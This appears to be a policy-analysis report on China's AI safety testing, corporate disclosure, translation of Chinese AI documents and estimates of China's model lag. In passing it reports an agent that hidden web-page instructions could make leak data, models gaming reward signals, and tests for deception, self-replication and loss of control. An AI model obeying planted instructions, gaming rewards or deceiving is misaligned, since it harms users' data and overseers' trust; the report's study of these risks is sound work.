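Much of the Chinese government's involvement in AI safety is testing. CAICT, the think tank under the industry ministry, released its first safety evaluations of AI models in April 2024. In its 2025 assessments it rated 15 models by risk but anonymised most of the results, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter. Outsiders can therefore see that testing takes place, but usually not how a particular company's model did. Ding also found hallucination results in CAICT's 2025 governance report,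 which showed that all 15 models stated false information as fact more than 10% of the time. Some Western analysts would call that a quality problem, so whether such tests count as safety work again depends on the definition.

The announcement of a benchmark is weak evidence of continuing work. In ChinAI's *Abandoned?*, Ding revisited three Chinese safety benchmarks, including CAICT's, to see whether their developers had maintained them. An analyst who only counted launches would count an abandoned benchmark the same as one in regular use. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, describes a state-led effort to develop another, aimed at problems such as data leaks and hallucinations.

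Other Chinese tests cover much the same risks as those of American developers. Shanghai AI Laboratory published a roughly 100-page assessment of about 20 Chinese and Western models. It looked at hacking, deception, self-replication, the automation of AI research and help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. According to the newsletter Import AI, the findings resembled those of Western laboratories, including that reasoning models were generally more capable and less safe. In a paper count, a project of this size is at most one item, the same as a short workshop paper.

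In early 2026, several Chinese government bodies warned about the AI agent OpenClaw after it spread rapidly in the country, according to Concordia's newsletter AI Safety in China. In February, the industry ministry warned through its vulnerability database that some versions had security risks. In March, the national cybersecurity emergency team warned that instructions hidden in web pages could make the agent leak data. A major standards body then published a 90-page report on agent safety that sets out 11 threats and proposes eight new standards, according to the newsletter's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

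This is practical safety work, but little of it concerns catastrophic risk. For example, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* found that an official standard on responding to AI emergencies mentions frontier risks only briefly. That may be changing, since *AI Safety in China* reported in September 2026 that the country's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and AI's biological risks. China has also set up an AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself as a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

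Company practice is the hardest part of safety work to measure. In the autumn of 2026, Concordia AI reported on ByteDance's new safety department, DeepSeek's methods for stopping agents from gaming their reward signal, Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3, and Moonshot's limits on Kimi's ability to help with cyberattacks. Measures like these may do more to prevent harm than a published paper. But outsiders can seldom learn from an announcement how many people work in a safety department, or whether it can delay a release.

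### Tests that companies do not publish

Chinese companies publish few safety results for the models they release. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), it found published safety results that it could match to a specific model for only 31 of them, including nine with results available by launch day. It found no safety disclosure at all for 813 models, and the other 13 had some disclosure but no result for the particular model.

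The 3.6% figure may understate how common disclosure is for the models that matter most. An average of 95 releases per company must include many small or specialised models, so a company could report on every flagship model and still have a low percentage. The figure is also hard to interpret without an equivalent one for American companies. But developers are free to publish results for their main models on launch day, and nine cases in more than five years is very few.

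The figure does not measure how much testing took place, because companies could have tested their models privately. For example, the AI policy newsletter Transformer noted in *The problem with DeepSeek* that the documentation for DeepSeek's V3.2 model did not mention any pre-release safety tests. It concluded that DeepSeek did not appear to have done any, but accepted that the company might have kept the results to itself. Press reports have described internal DeepSeek tests for frontier risks whose results the company has not published.

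DeepSeek's R1 paper shows how much the public record can change while the model stays the same. The version DeepSeek posted online in January 2025 contained little about safety, but the version *Nature* published that September, after peer review, included more. Someone who judged the company by this paper would have reached a different view in February than in October. The added material is less useful for judging how careful DeepSeek was before releasing R1, because tests done for reviewers months later could not have stopped or delayed the release.

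Chinese companies do not publish all of their testing, so published results show only the minimum amount they do. The true amount is unknown, and reports from unnamed sources are not enough to estimate it. A private test is also less valuable than a published one, because outsiders cannot check its method or learn from its results.

### What disclosure indices measure

Several indices try to turn evidence like this into a score. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), from an American non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, asks seven independent experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. It is based mainly on public information, along with a survey that companies can choose to answer. These are some of its grades from July 2026:

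| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Information sharing | Answered survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | C+ | C+ | B- | B+ | Yes |
| Meta (US) | D+ | D+ | D- | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai (China) | D- | F | C- | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | D- | F | C- | D | No |
| xAI (US) | F | D- | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek (China) | F | F | D- | D- | No |
| Mistral (France) | F | F | F | D- | No |

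The Chinese companies do worst where the grade depends on what a company publishes about its own testing. All three get an F for risk assessment, which covers dangerous-capability tests and outside reviews. They do better on current harms, where Z.ai and Alibaba are ahead of Meta and xAI. That grade includes how models perform on safety benchmarks run by others. If the companies simply neglected safety, their models would probably do badly on those benchmarks too.

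The comparison is limited because the current harms grade also covers matters such as privacy, watermarking and military use. A model can also refuse harmful requests reliably even if its developer never checked whether it could help make a biological weapon. The grades suggest that Z.ai and Alibaba do more safety work than their overall scores imply, but not that they run the particular tests for which they got an F.

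Answering the survey seems to have made little difference to a company's grade. Z.ai answered it and Alibaba did not, yet they scored 0.88 and 0.87 overall on a scale where a C is worth 2.0. Two of the four companies that did not respond, xAI and Mistral, are Western, and both also failed overall.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice when companies control what they disclose. It gives its reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation so that they do not judge Chinese companies by American and European habits of voluntary self-governance and public documentation. One of the seven reviewers, Yi Zeng, heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. These steps reduce the bias but do not remove it, because some indicators still measure whether a company takes part in schemes such as the G7's reporting process or the EU's code of practice.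 Companies that sell mainly in China have less reason to join these schemes.

For some indicators, though, not publishing is itself a failing. None of the three Chinese companies has published a safety framework, a document that sets out which risks would make a company delay or restrict a model. Such a framework is partly meant to let outsiders hold the company to it, and they cannot do that if it is private. The reviewers also criticised the Chinese companies for leaving extreme risks to government guidance, which they called "complete passivity". But much of a company's safety work in China consists of meeting official requirements, so a grade for independent initiative will miss some of that work even when the reviewers know the rules.

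Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index avoids part of this problem because it is designed to measure transparency rather than safety. Its scores can show which developers disclose more, but a low score is not evidence that a developer did no testing.

### The case that the shortfall is real

Some of the best evidence for a real shortfall comes from within China, where neither language nor access to Chinese journals is a problem. AI Safety in China reports that a major state-affiliated think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. The think tank accepted that advanced AI could escape human control but ranked the risk as a medium-to-low priority because it thought this unlikely soon. Officials and companies that share this view have little reason to spend much on preventing it.

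Concordia AI has also found weaknesses in frontier models through its own testing. In its report on the first quarter of 2026, it concluded that safeguards against misuse were improving but those against loss of control were stagnating. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. These results measure how models behave rather than how much safety work went into them, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that Chinese developers are doing all the necessary safety work without publicizing it.

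Attitudes among laboratory leaders may be shifting. Tang Jie of Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) has written that safety is "no longer an ancillary feature" but a precondition for powerful AI. The newsletter Inferential Gap argues that American AI leaders have heavily shaped Tang's thinking on safety, and notes that Tang refers to research concepts from American laboratories. This suggests that the Chinese field follows American work closely but has been slower to set its own direction, although one leader's remarks are weak evidence about a whole country.

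Outside observers reach similar conclusions. In the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) has the impression that Chinese companies increasingly expect AI to match human abilities but do not yet expect it to go far beyond them, which would help explain why they spend less effort on loss of control. The post also describes an article of 16 November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, which warned that AI could develop goals of its own and threaten human survival. The article did not call for slower development, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. In the Bloomberg column *The AI arms race has a new front*, Thorbecke (2026) argues that safety is becoming harder for China's AI industry to treat as a sideshow, which implies that the industry has been doing so.

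Nick Corvino argued in a ChinaTalk essay, summarised by EconoTimes, that independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money" and few full-time posts to move into. The available statistics cannot confirm this, because although Chinese donors gave 14.6 billion yuan to scientific research in 2023, nobody reports how much went to AI safety. The legal barriers are clearer. Foreign non-profits must register an office in China or work through a Chinese partner, and money for temporary projects must pass through the partner's bank account. These rules make it hard to set up independent organisations like those that test models and criticise companies in the United States and Britain. They also help explain why most research groups on Concordia's list are at universities.

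## What goes wrong when Chinese AI documents are translated?

Analysts can count papers without reading them, but they have to read plans, standards and speeches. Most foreigners read the Chinese ones in translation, and four kinds of error are common. A Chinese word may have two English meanings, so the translator has to pick one. Readers may misjudge how much authority a document has. Translators may favour atypical documents. And a translation may leave out background that Chinese readers already have.

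### Safety or security?

TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, issued a technical standard for testing what chatbots and other generative AI services produce. Its Chinese title is 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求, literally "generative AI services *anquan* basic requirements". CSET translates the title with "Basic Safety Requirements", which differs slightly from the official English. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a study of Chinese institutions that resemble the American and British AI safety institutes, translates *anquan* as "safety/security".

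Readers who see *anquan* translated as "safety" may expect tests of whether a model could deceive people or help someone make a weapon, while "security" suggests protection against hackers or protection of the state. The tests cover bias, privacy violations and political control over content, which fits neither expectation well. An early draft mentioned long-term risks, including deception by AI and the production of biological weapons. When TC260 began turning the document into a more authoritative national standard, the first draft of that standard left these risks out. The title still contained *anquan*, so anyone who followed only the titles would have missed the change that mattered most for frontier safety.

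Even official translators cannot use one English word throughout for *anquan*, which can mean "safety" or "security". TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) has "safety" in its official English title, but its "safety risks", as listed in DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024), include data leaks, backdoors and "computing infrastructure security". In that list, "safety" and "security" both translate *anquan*. A count of how often a translated document mentions safety therefore partly reflects the translator's choices.

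Translating 安全 as "safety" or "security" can also change what a government seems to have promised. The State Council, China's cabinet, included 安全评估和管控能力 among its goals for 2025 in its *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017), the New Generation AI Development Plan. DigiChina, a translation and analysis project now at Stanford University, translates this as "AI security assessment and control capabilities" in its *Full Translation* (2017). The Foundation for Law and International Affairs' *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2023) uses "safety assessment" instead. "Safety" sounds like a promise to test AI for dangerous behaviour, and "security" like a promise to vet it for threats to the state. A later part of the plan covers both, starting with AI's effects on national security and state secrets, then calling for tests of how risky, uncertain and explainable AI systems are.

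Translation can affect when Chinese leaders appear to have started worrying about AI safety. At a 2018 meeting on AI, the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making group, called for AI that is 安全、可靠、可控. DigiChina translated this at the time as "secure, reliable, and controllable", though many others translate 安全 as "safe". In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on the Politburo's second meeting on AI in April 2025, Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI cite the phrase as evidence that leaders have mentioned safety since 2018. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, concludes from the context that the phrase was about national security and sovereign control over AI, and finds the first clear sign of top-level interest in frontier safety in 2023.

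The surrounding text sometimes helps show whether *anquan* means "safety" or "security". In July 2024 the party leadership called for a system of AI *anquan* oversight. The official English version uses "safety", while other writers have used "security". Sheehan noted that the clause appears in a passage on public hazards, after food and drug safety and biosafety, and that the leadership dealt with AI-generated content in a separate section. The clause therefore most likely refers to large-scale threats to the public. But some doubt remains, because an official explainer published afterwards listed AI's effects on jobs, privacy and international relations.

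### A plan mistaken for an achievement

The 2017 plan called for China to keep pace with the world's most advanced AI by 2020, lead in some areas by 2025 and lead overall by 2030. As Ding argued in 2023, many Western observers took the plan to mean that China was already a leader, and prominent figures called it a "Sputnik moment". They misjudged the kind of authority the plan had. A State Council plan carries great weight with the ministries and provincial governments that have to implement it, but it is poor evidence of what laboratories can do.

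The State Council claimed a world lead in speech and image recognition, but its admission that China's AI as a whole was behind that of developed countries should have made readers cautious. It described the gap as "fairly large" (差距较大) in basic theory, core algorithms, high-end chips and several other areas. DigiChina's translation mentions an overall gap but merges two clauses here, so that China is merely "lacking major original results" in those areas. The admission therefore sounds milder in English than in Chinese.

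Translators also disagreed about the main goal for 2030, to become a 世界主要人工智能创新中心. DigiChina translates this as "the world's primary AI innovation center", the Foundation for Law and International Affairs uses "the major", and 中国经贸聚焦's English-language magazine article *China's Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2017) uses "premier". Chinese has no articles and 主要 can mean "main" or "major", so "a major AI innovation centre" is also possible, and would sound less like a bid for supremacy. The ambition is clear in any translation, though, because the same sentence sets the goal of reaching a world-leading level overall.

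Better translation would not have prevented the misreading. DigiChina called China's 2017 AI development plan "aspirational" in its introduction. NEDO, a Japanese government agency, told readers of its provisional translation, *次世代人工知能発展計画* (2017), to check the Chinese original before quoting it or making important decisions. Ding's point about the plan holds whichever country is ahead, because the plan's targets don't measure what China has achieved.

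Readers can make the same mistake about regulation. Sheehan and Singer's *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025) describes version 2.0 of TC260's safety framework as non-binding and compares it to the voluntary risk management framework of NIST, the American standards agency. Yet Digital Policy Alert, a policy tracker, classes the framework as "Cybersecurity regulation" in its entry *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted the Artificial Intelligence Safety Governance Framework*. ETO's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)* lists the first version as "enacted", a word that English speakers normally use for laws. A user of either database could easily conclude that China legally required companies to address the risks in the framework.

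TC260 is also turning the framework into standards. Four months after the first version, it published a draft list of the standards needed to implement the framework, and some of those, on labelling AI-generated content, have since taken effect. Ten days after version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading AI risks. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding rules much faster than the United States does.

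Authority is harder to judge when a document comes from a party publication. The November 2026 article in *Qiushi* warned of an 智能爆发. The term could mean "intelligence explosion", the usual English term for AI that improves itself at an accelerating rate, but jacquesthibs reports that some Chinese readers take it as a looser "intelligence burst". jacquesthibs also cites Sheehan's view that no outlet of comparable authority had used such strong language about existential risk. Readers who prefer "burst" and see the article as only the journal's opinion will see a much weaker warning.

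### Who chooses what to translate

A few small teams produce much of the careful English translation of Chinese AI documents, and CSET is among the most productive. It has used an outside contractor to translate and its own editor to check the result, as with its *AI Innovation Action Plan for Institutions of Higher Education*. CSET numbers its translations. A standard translated in early April 2024 is number 588, and *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo*, from late April 2025, is number 643. That suggests about 55 translations in just under 13 months, or about one a week, and not all of them are about AI.

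The other teams publish less or cover a narrower range. Four specialists translated the 2017 plan for DigiChina within two weeks of its release, but DigiChina sent out only a handful of newsletters between 2023 and 2025. Readers of Ding's ChinAI newsletter vote on what to feature, and they chose the CAICT report on safety governance, although Ding had hoped for an article about people who resist AI. Concordia AI concentrates on safety. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, publishes translations on many Chinese policy topics beside the Chinese text and asks readers to report errors.

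These teams often choose the same documents. The official report on the April 2025 Politburo meeting has at least three English versions, by CSET, CSIS and Geopolitechs (*China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study*). This is sensible because the leadership's words matter and the text is short. But someone who reads mainly such documents will learn much more about the top leaders than about provinces, companies or testing laboratories. That could encourage another misconception Ding has described, that China's AI policy is highly centralised, when bureaucratic, local and corporate interests often conflict.

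The choice of what to translate can bias the picture of Chinese safety work in either direction. A reader of Concordia AI's newsletter sees a lot of concern about AI risks and little of the rest of the Chinese debate, in which safety may be a minor topic. Readers who see no translations on the subject may assume that nobody in China discusses it. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* finds this assumption common among people who do not read Chinese, and profiles three prominent scientists who do discuss it. One of them, Huang Tiejun, wrote as early as 2015 about machines surpassing the human brain. Most of the material in the profiles comes from speeches and articles for Chinese audiences that nobody had promoted abroad, so it is unlikely to be propaganda for foreigners.

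### What a literal translation leaves out

Even an accurate translation can mislead readers who lack the background. At the April 2025 meeting, Xi Jinping called for AI hardware and software that is 自主可控, which Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* translates as "autonomous and controllable". DigiChina's editor explains that 自主 clearly refers to independence from problematic foreign suppliers or interference, so Xi was talking about chips and software that other countries could not cut off. An English reader who works on AI safety might instead think that Xi wanted people to keep control of autonomous AI systems.

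Foreign readers may also not know what kind of event a document describes. CSET explains in translator's notes that the Politburo holds study sessions roughly every six weeks, each on one policy issue and with a lecture by an outside expert. It had held only one earlier session on AI. The session was therefore less unusual than a special meeting, but still a sign that AI was a priority. Helen Toner of CSET pointed out in the DigiChina forum that the lecturer, Zheng Nanning, was an older specialist in computer vision, and so not an obvious choice if the leaders had wanted to hear about the latest language models.

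Foreign readers can also misjudge whom a document was written for. Sheehan and Singer conclude that TC260's safety framework was mostly for Chinese officials and companies, though foreigners might see it as mainly diplomatic because both versions came with an official English translation. TC260 released version 2.0 during a domestic cybersecurity event, even though the United Nations General Assembly was only a week away, and the first version had already led to Chinese standards. The framework is therefore better evidence of what Chinese experts think about AI risks than if it had been written mainly to impress foreigners.

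### What machine translation has changed

Machine translation can now cheaply produce a readable English version of almost any public Chinese document. It helps most with selection, because analysts no longer have to wait for a small translation team to choose a report. ETO links each article in its Scout service to a full machine translation. One editor checks Scout's machine-drafted summaries against the Chinese and a second reviews the result, so the editors now spend most of their time choosing and checking. ETO still warns that errors may remain and advises users to cite the original articles.

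Machine translation has not removed the ambiguity of *anquan*, which can mean "safety" or "security". CADE's *China releases version 2.0 of AI security governance framework*, a notice on a digital policy website, still contains the words "ChatGPT said:" above its opening paragraph. It calls the document the "AI Security Governance Framework", although TC260's own English title has "Safety", and it doesn't mention the other meaning. Only a user who already knew about the ambiguity could have asked ChatGPT to flag it. One careless notice is little evidence of how often this happens, and there seems to be no published test of how well current models handle such terms in Chinese AI policy.

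Machine translation cannot correct misjudgments about a document's authority. The database entries about TC260's framework got its legal status wrong even though official English versions were available. Even a perfect translation of the 2017 plan would still be a list of targets. A language model can be used to assess a document's status or supply missing background, but this is analysis rather than translation, and someone has to check it. Models also cannot translate documents that analysts cannot obtain, such as CNKI journal articles that their institutions can no longer access.

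### Is China racing to build general AI?

Many people who disagree about whether China is racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) read Chinese well, so translation can explain only part of the dispute. AGI usually means AI that can match or outperform people at most mental tasks. The Chinese term is 通用人工智能, literally "general artificial intelligence". Heide notes in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* that translators also use "AGI" or "general-purpose artificial intelligence", depending on context.

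In April 2023 the Politburo said that China should attach importance to developing 通用人工智能. Heide used "general artificial intelligence" for the term, but Jiang and Feng's South China Morning Post report, *China's leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks*, used "AGI". The statement could be read as endorsing the pursuit of human-level machines or as calling for more versatile models like ChatGPT. A state-run newspaper defined the term as AI with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability", which describes more than a chatbot but does not mention human level.

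William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of CSET think the difference between the Chinese and English terms for AGI is a distraction. They told Kuo, in an interview published as *Chinese artificial general intelligence myths and misinformation*, that their team had studied thousands of Chinese AI documents and found the two terms used interchangeably, often with "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese. They concluded that both countries have the same goal. This is good evidence of how Chinese scientists use the term, but weaker evidence of what officials mean by it. Hannas's CSET team had itself rejected "AGI" as ambiguous in a 2022 paper.

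Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke reach the opposite conclusion in The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025). The two camps often use the same evidence:

| Chinese evidence | Read as pursuit of AGI | Read as something else |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 plan | General intelligence was a core research target (Jamestown Foundation) | The plan rarely mentions general systems (Heide) |
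| Report on the April 2025 Politburo meeting | Tacit endorsement of AGI as attainable (Jamestown Foundation) | No mention of AGI (Toner); China wants to compete through adoption (Loke) |
| August 2025 "AI+" policy | "Applied AGI" became a national benchmark (Jamestown Foundation) | The priority is using AI across the economy (Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke) |
| Experts' doubts about large language models | China is exploring other routes to AGI (Hannas and colleagues) | Advisers do not think AGI is imminent (Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke) |

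The Jamestown Foundation's case is weakest for the earliest document. It rests partly on one research topic in the 2017 plan, 通用人工智能数学模型与理论, which can mean "mathematical models and theory of general AI" or "general mathematical models and theory of AI". DigiChina's translation, "common AI data models", is closer to the second, but it renders 数学 ("mathematical") as "data". The Jamestown article also contradicts itself by later saying that policy in 2017 and 2018 stopped short of using the term 通用人工智能. Another passage in the plan would have been better evidence. It calls for "hybrid" intelligence that approaches or exceeds the human level, although the State Council meant people and machines working together.

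The AI+ policy from China's State Council, *国务院关于深入实施"人工智能+"行动的意见* (2025), aims for more than 70% of potential users to have new AI devices, agents and similar applications by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. China could meet these targets without AGI. The passages the Jamestown Foundation quotes are about agents and large models, and none contains the Chinese term for AGI. Jamestown's better evidence of state interest in AGI comes from institutions. In 2020, for example, the science ministry and the Beijing government backed a new institute to build general agents with core human cognitive abilities.

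The two sides interpret the scientists' doubts differently partly because they are answering different questions. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses research papers, public statements and government plans to show that leading scientists consider it unwise to rely on language models alone. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes state-funded institutes that are trying other approaches, which shows that China pursues AGI research. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke ask whether the leadership has made AGI a national priority and is spending accordingly, and they find no sign of a huge state project. These findings can both be true, because a government can fund several approaches to a distant goal without racing to reach it.

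Since then, the evidence about companies has shifted towards Hannas's view. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) reports that experts have become less certain that China is not seriously pursuing AGI. A leaked transcript of an investor meeting in May 2026 showed that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was committed to building AGI, and Moonshot also states it as a goal. The evidence about the government has changed less. Sheehan told Thompson that Xi sees AI mainly as a technology that can help a huge number of industries, and that AI+ is China's biggest AI policy of recent years. At least some Chinese companies are therefore trying to build AGI, but a state-led race remains unproven. Figures on government spending and on who gets scarce computing power would be better evidence on that question than more translated speeches.

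## How far behind are Chinese models, and why do the estimates disagree?

In 2026, estimates of how far the best Chinese AI models trail the best American ones ranged from about five weeks to ten months, and most were between three and eight months. The estimates disagree mainly because analysts choose different tests, count from different dates and compare different sets of models. Language and missing publications explain very little of the spread, because most of the leading Chinese models are open-weight and analysts can test them directly.

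### Four estimates from early 2026

A week after DeepSeek released its V4 Pro model on 24 April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published an evaluation of it. CAISI tested V4 on nine benchmarks covering cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two were held-out benchmarks, whose questions are not public, so the model cannot have trained on them. CAISI (2026) concluded that V4 was about eight months behind the frontier, roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025.

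DeepSeek estimated its own lag at three to six months in its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). On standard reasoning benchmarks, V4 beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, which were then four to five months old, but fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were about two months old. DeepSeek's estimate therefore overstated its lag, if anything, but it covered only reasoning. On agent tasks, in which a model works through many steps with software tools, DeepSeek's internal tests placed V4 above Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, then seven months old, and close to Claude Opus 4.5, then five months old. For this kind of work, DeepSeek's results were close to CAISI's estimate.

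CAISI's report makes the disagreement look larger by comparing its own estimate of eight months with a lag of two months. CAISI inferred the two-month figure from DeepSeek's benchmark data, but DeepSeek itself had claimed a longer lag. *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, treats DeepSeek's estimate as broadly consistent with an American lead of about seven months.

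The research group Epoch AI also found an average gap of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. Epoch combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For each day, it takes the best Chinese model so far and works out how long ago the leading American model was last at that level, treating scores within one point as equal. The 14-month gap dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. The data behind the average stop around the end of 2025. Applying the same method to scores Epoch published in May 2026 puts Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released that April, about five months behind.

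Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 put the top American model 2.7% ahead, according to Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026).

### How CAISI turns test scores into a rating

CAISI uses a method from exam research called item response theory. It treats each model as a student with a certain ability and each benchmark task as an exam question with a certain difficulty. The chance that a model solves a task depends only on the difference between the two:

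**probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))**

This is the logistic function. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time, and it does better on easier tasks. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the actual results, which for the V4 evaluation came from 35 models and 16 benchmarks. It then converts the abilities into ratings like those of chess players, in which an extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. (Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1.)

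GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, has a rating of 1,260 and V4 has 800:

**10^((1,260 − 800) ÷ 400) = 10^1.15 ≈ 14**

GPT-5.5's odds on any given task are therefore about 14 times those of V4. If GPT-5.5 solves a task 80% of the time, V4's odds are 4 ÷ 14, or about 0.28, which means a success rate of about 22%. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, V4 would succeed about 7% of the time. (In the V4 evaluation CAISI described the scale as a threefold increase per 200 points. That is a rounded figure, and using it would make the ratio about 12.5.)

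Scores on individual benchmarks look much closer than this. The last column below shows GPT-5.5's odds divided by V4's, calculated from the average scores.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 96% | 1.0 |
| FrontierScience (science) | 79% | 74% | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 81% | 74% | 1.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96% | 90% | 2.7 |
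| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 79% | 46% | 4.4 |
| PortBench (software) | 78% | 44% | 4.5 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | 71% | 32% | 5.2 |

On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, both models score close to the maximum, so the better one can lead by only a little. V4 is furthest behind on the last three benchmarks, none of which DeepSeek included in its report. PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 are the two held-out tests.

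Even on those three, the ratio is far below 14, partly because averaging scores across easy and hard tasks hides some of the difference. Suppose GPT-5.5 solves 99% of the easy half of a test and 50% of the hard half. If its odds of success were 14 times V4's on every task, V4 would solve about 88% and 7%. The averages would be about 75% and 47%, and the odds calculated from them would differ by a factor of only about three.

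CAISI's rating also depends on how it weights subjects. It weights the five areas equally, so one abstract reasoning benchmark, on which V4 did badly, counts as much as three mathematics benchmarks together, on which V4 nearly matched GPT-5.5. Someone interested only in mathematics could reasonably consider the two models close.

### Why a gap of 2.7% says little

The AI Index figure also compares ratings. According to Caixin Global, Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points in March 2026, 2.7% more than ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0. That puts the Chinese model at about 1,463, or 40 points lower. Leaderboards of this kind typically show users two anonymous answers and ask which is better. On the usual scale, 400 points again correspond to odds of 10 to 1, so a 40-point lead means that Opus 4.6 wins about 56% of comparisons:

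**10^(40 ÷ 400) ≈ 1.26, and 1.26 ÷ 2.26 ≈ 56%**

The percentage gap has no meaning of its own, because the zero point is arbitrary and only the difference between two ratings affects the predicted result. If the leaderboard subtracted 1,000 from every rating, the gap would be 8.6%, and if it added 1,000, the gap would be 1.6%, but Opus 4.6 would still win 56% of the time in both cases.

A 56% win rate is still a narrow lead, but it measures which answers users prefer, and both models can probably answer many of their questions well. CAISI rates models on solving tasks, many of them hard. It rated Opus 4.6 above V4 by 199 points, which gives Opus about three times the odds of solving a given task. V4 was the best Chinese model CAISI had tested, and it came out after Dola-Seed-2.0.

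By the Index's own measure, the American lead grew between February 2025 and March 2026. At the start of that period, DeepSeek's R1 was rated only 0.4%, or about six points, behind OpenAI's o1.

### From Kimi K3 to December 2026

Chinese developers have released several stronger models since V4. Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026, drew the most attention. Analysts thought it could narrow the gap with the United States within "weeks", according to *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026).

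How much K3 narrowed the gap depends on the index. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) compared K3's lag on Epoch's index with its lag on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used a different Artificial Analysis index, designed for comparisons over time.

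Other groups tested models from Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers overall ability. The UK's AI Security Institute looked at cybersecurity, and Clark (2026) summarises its results in *Import AI 465*. Barry uses an Epoch index to assess GLM-5.3's cybersecurity ability in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

| Chinese model | Basis of the estimate | Lag |
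|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Overall ability (CAISI) | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Narrow cybersecurity tasks (UK AI Security Institute) | 4.3 months |
| Kimi K3 | Intelligence Index (scaling01) | 1.2–1.6 months |
| Kimi K3 | Progress Index, when weights came out (Raschka) | 95 days |
| Kimi K3 | ECI, preliminary score (scaling01) | 4.4–5.3 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity (Barry) | 6–7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Progress Index, when weights came out (Raschka) | 64 days |

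On general indices, the gap in late 2026 was around three months, but it was wider in some specialised areas. For example, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

The first official results for K3 were in cybersecurity, where it was well behind. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), UK and US government testers had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. On a benchmark of 41 software flaws, the leading models managed to run their own code on the target, the most serious outcome, for about 20 flaws, while K3 did so for none. The testers called the results preliminary and based K3's overall cyber rating on that benchmark alone.

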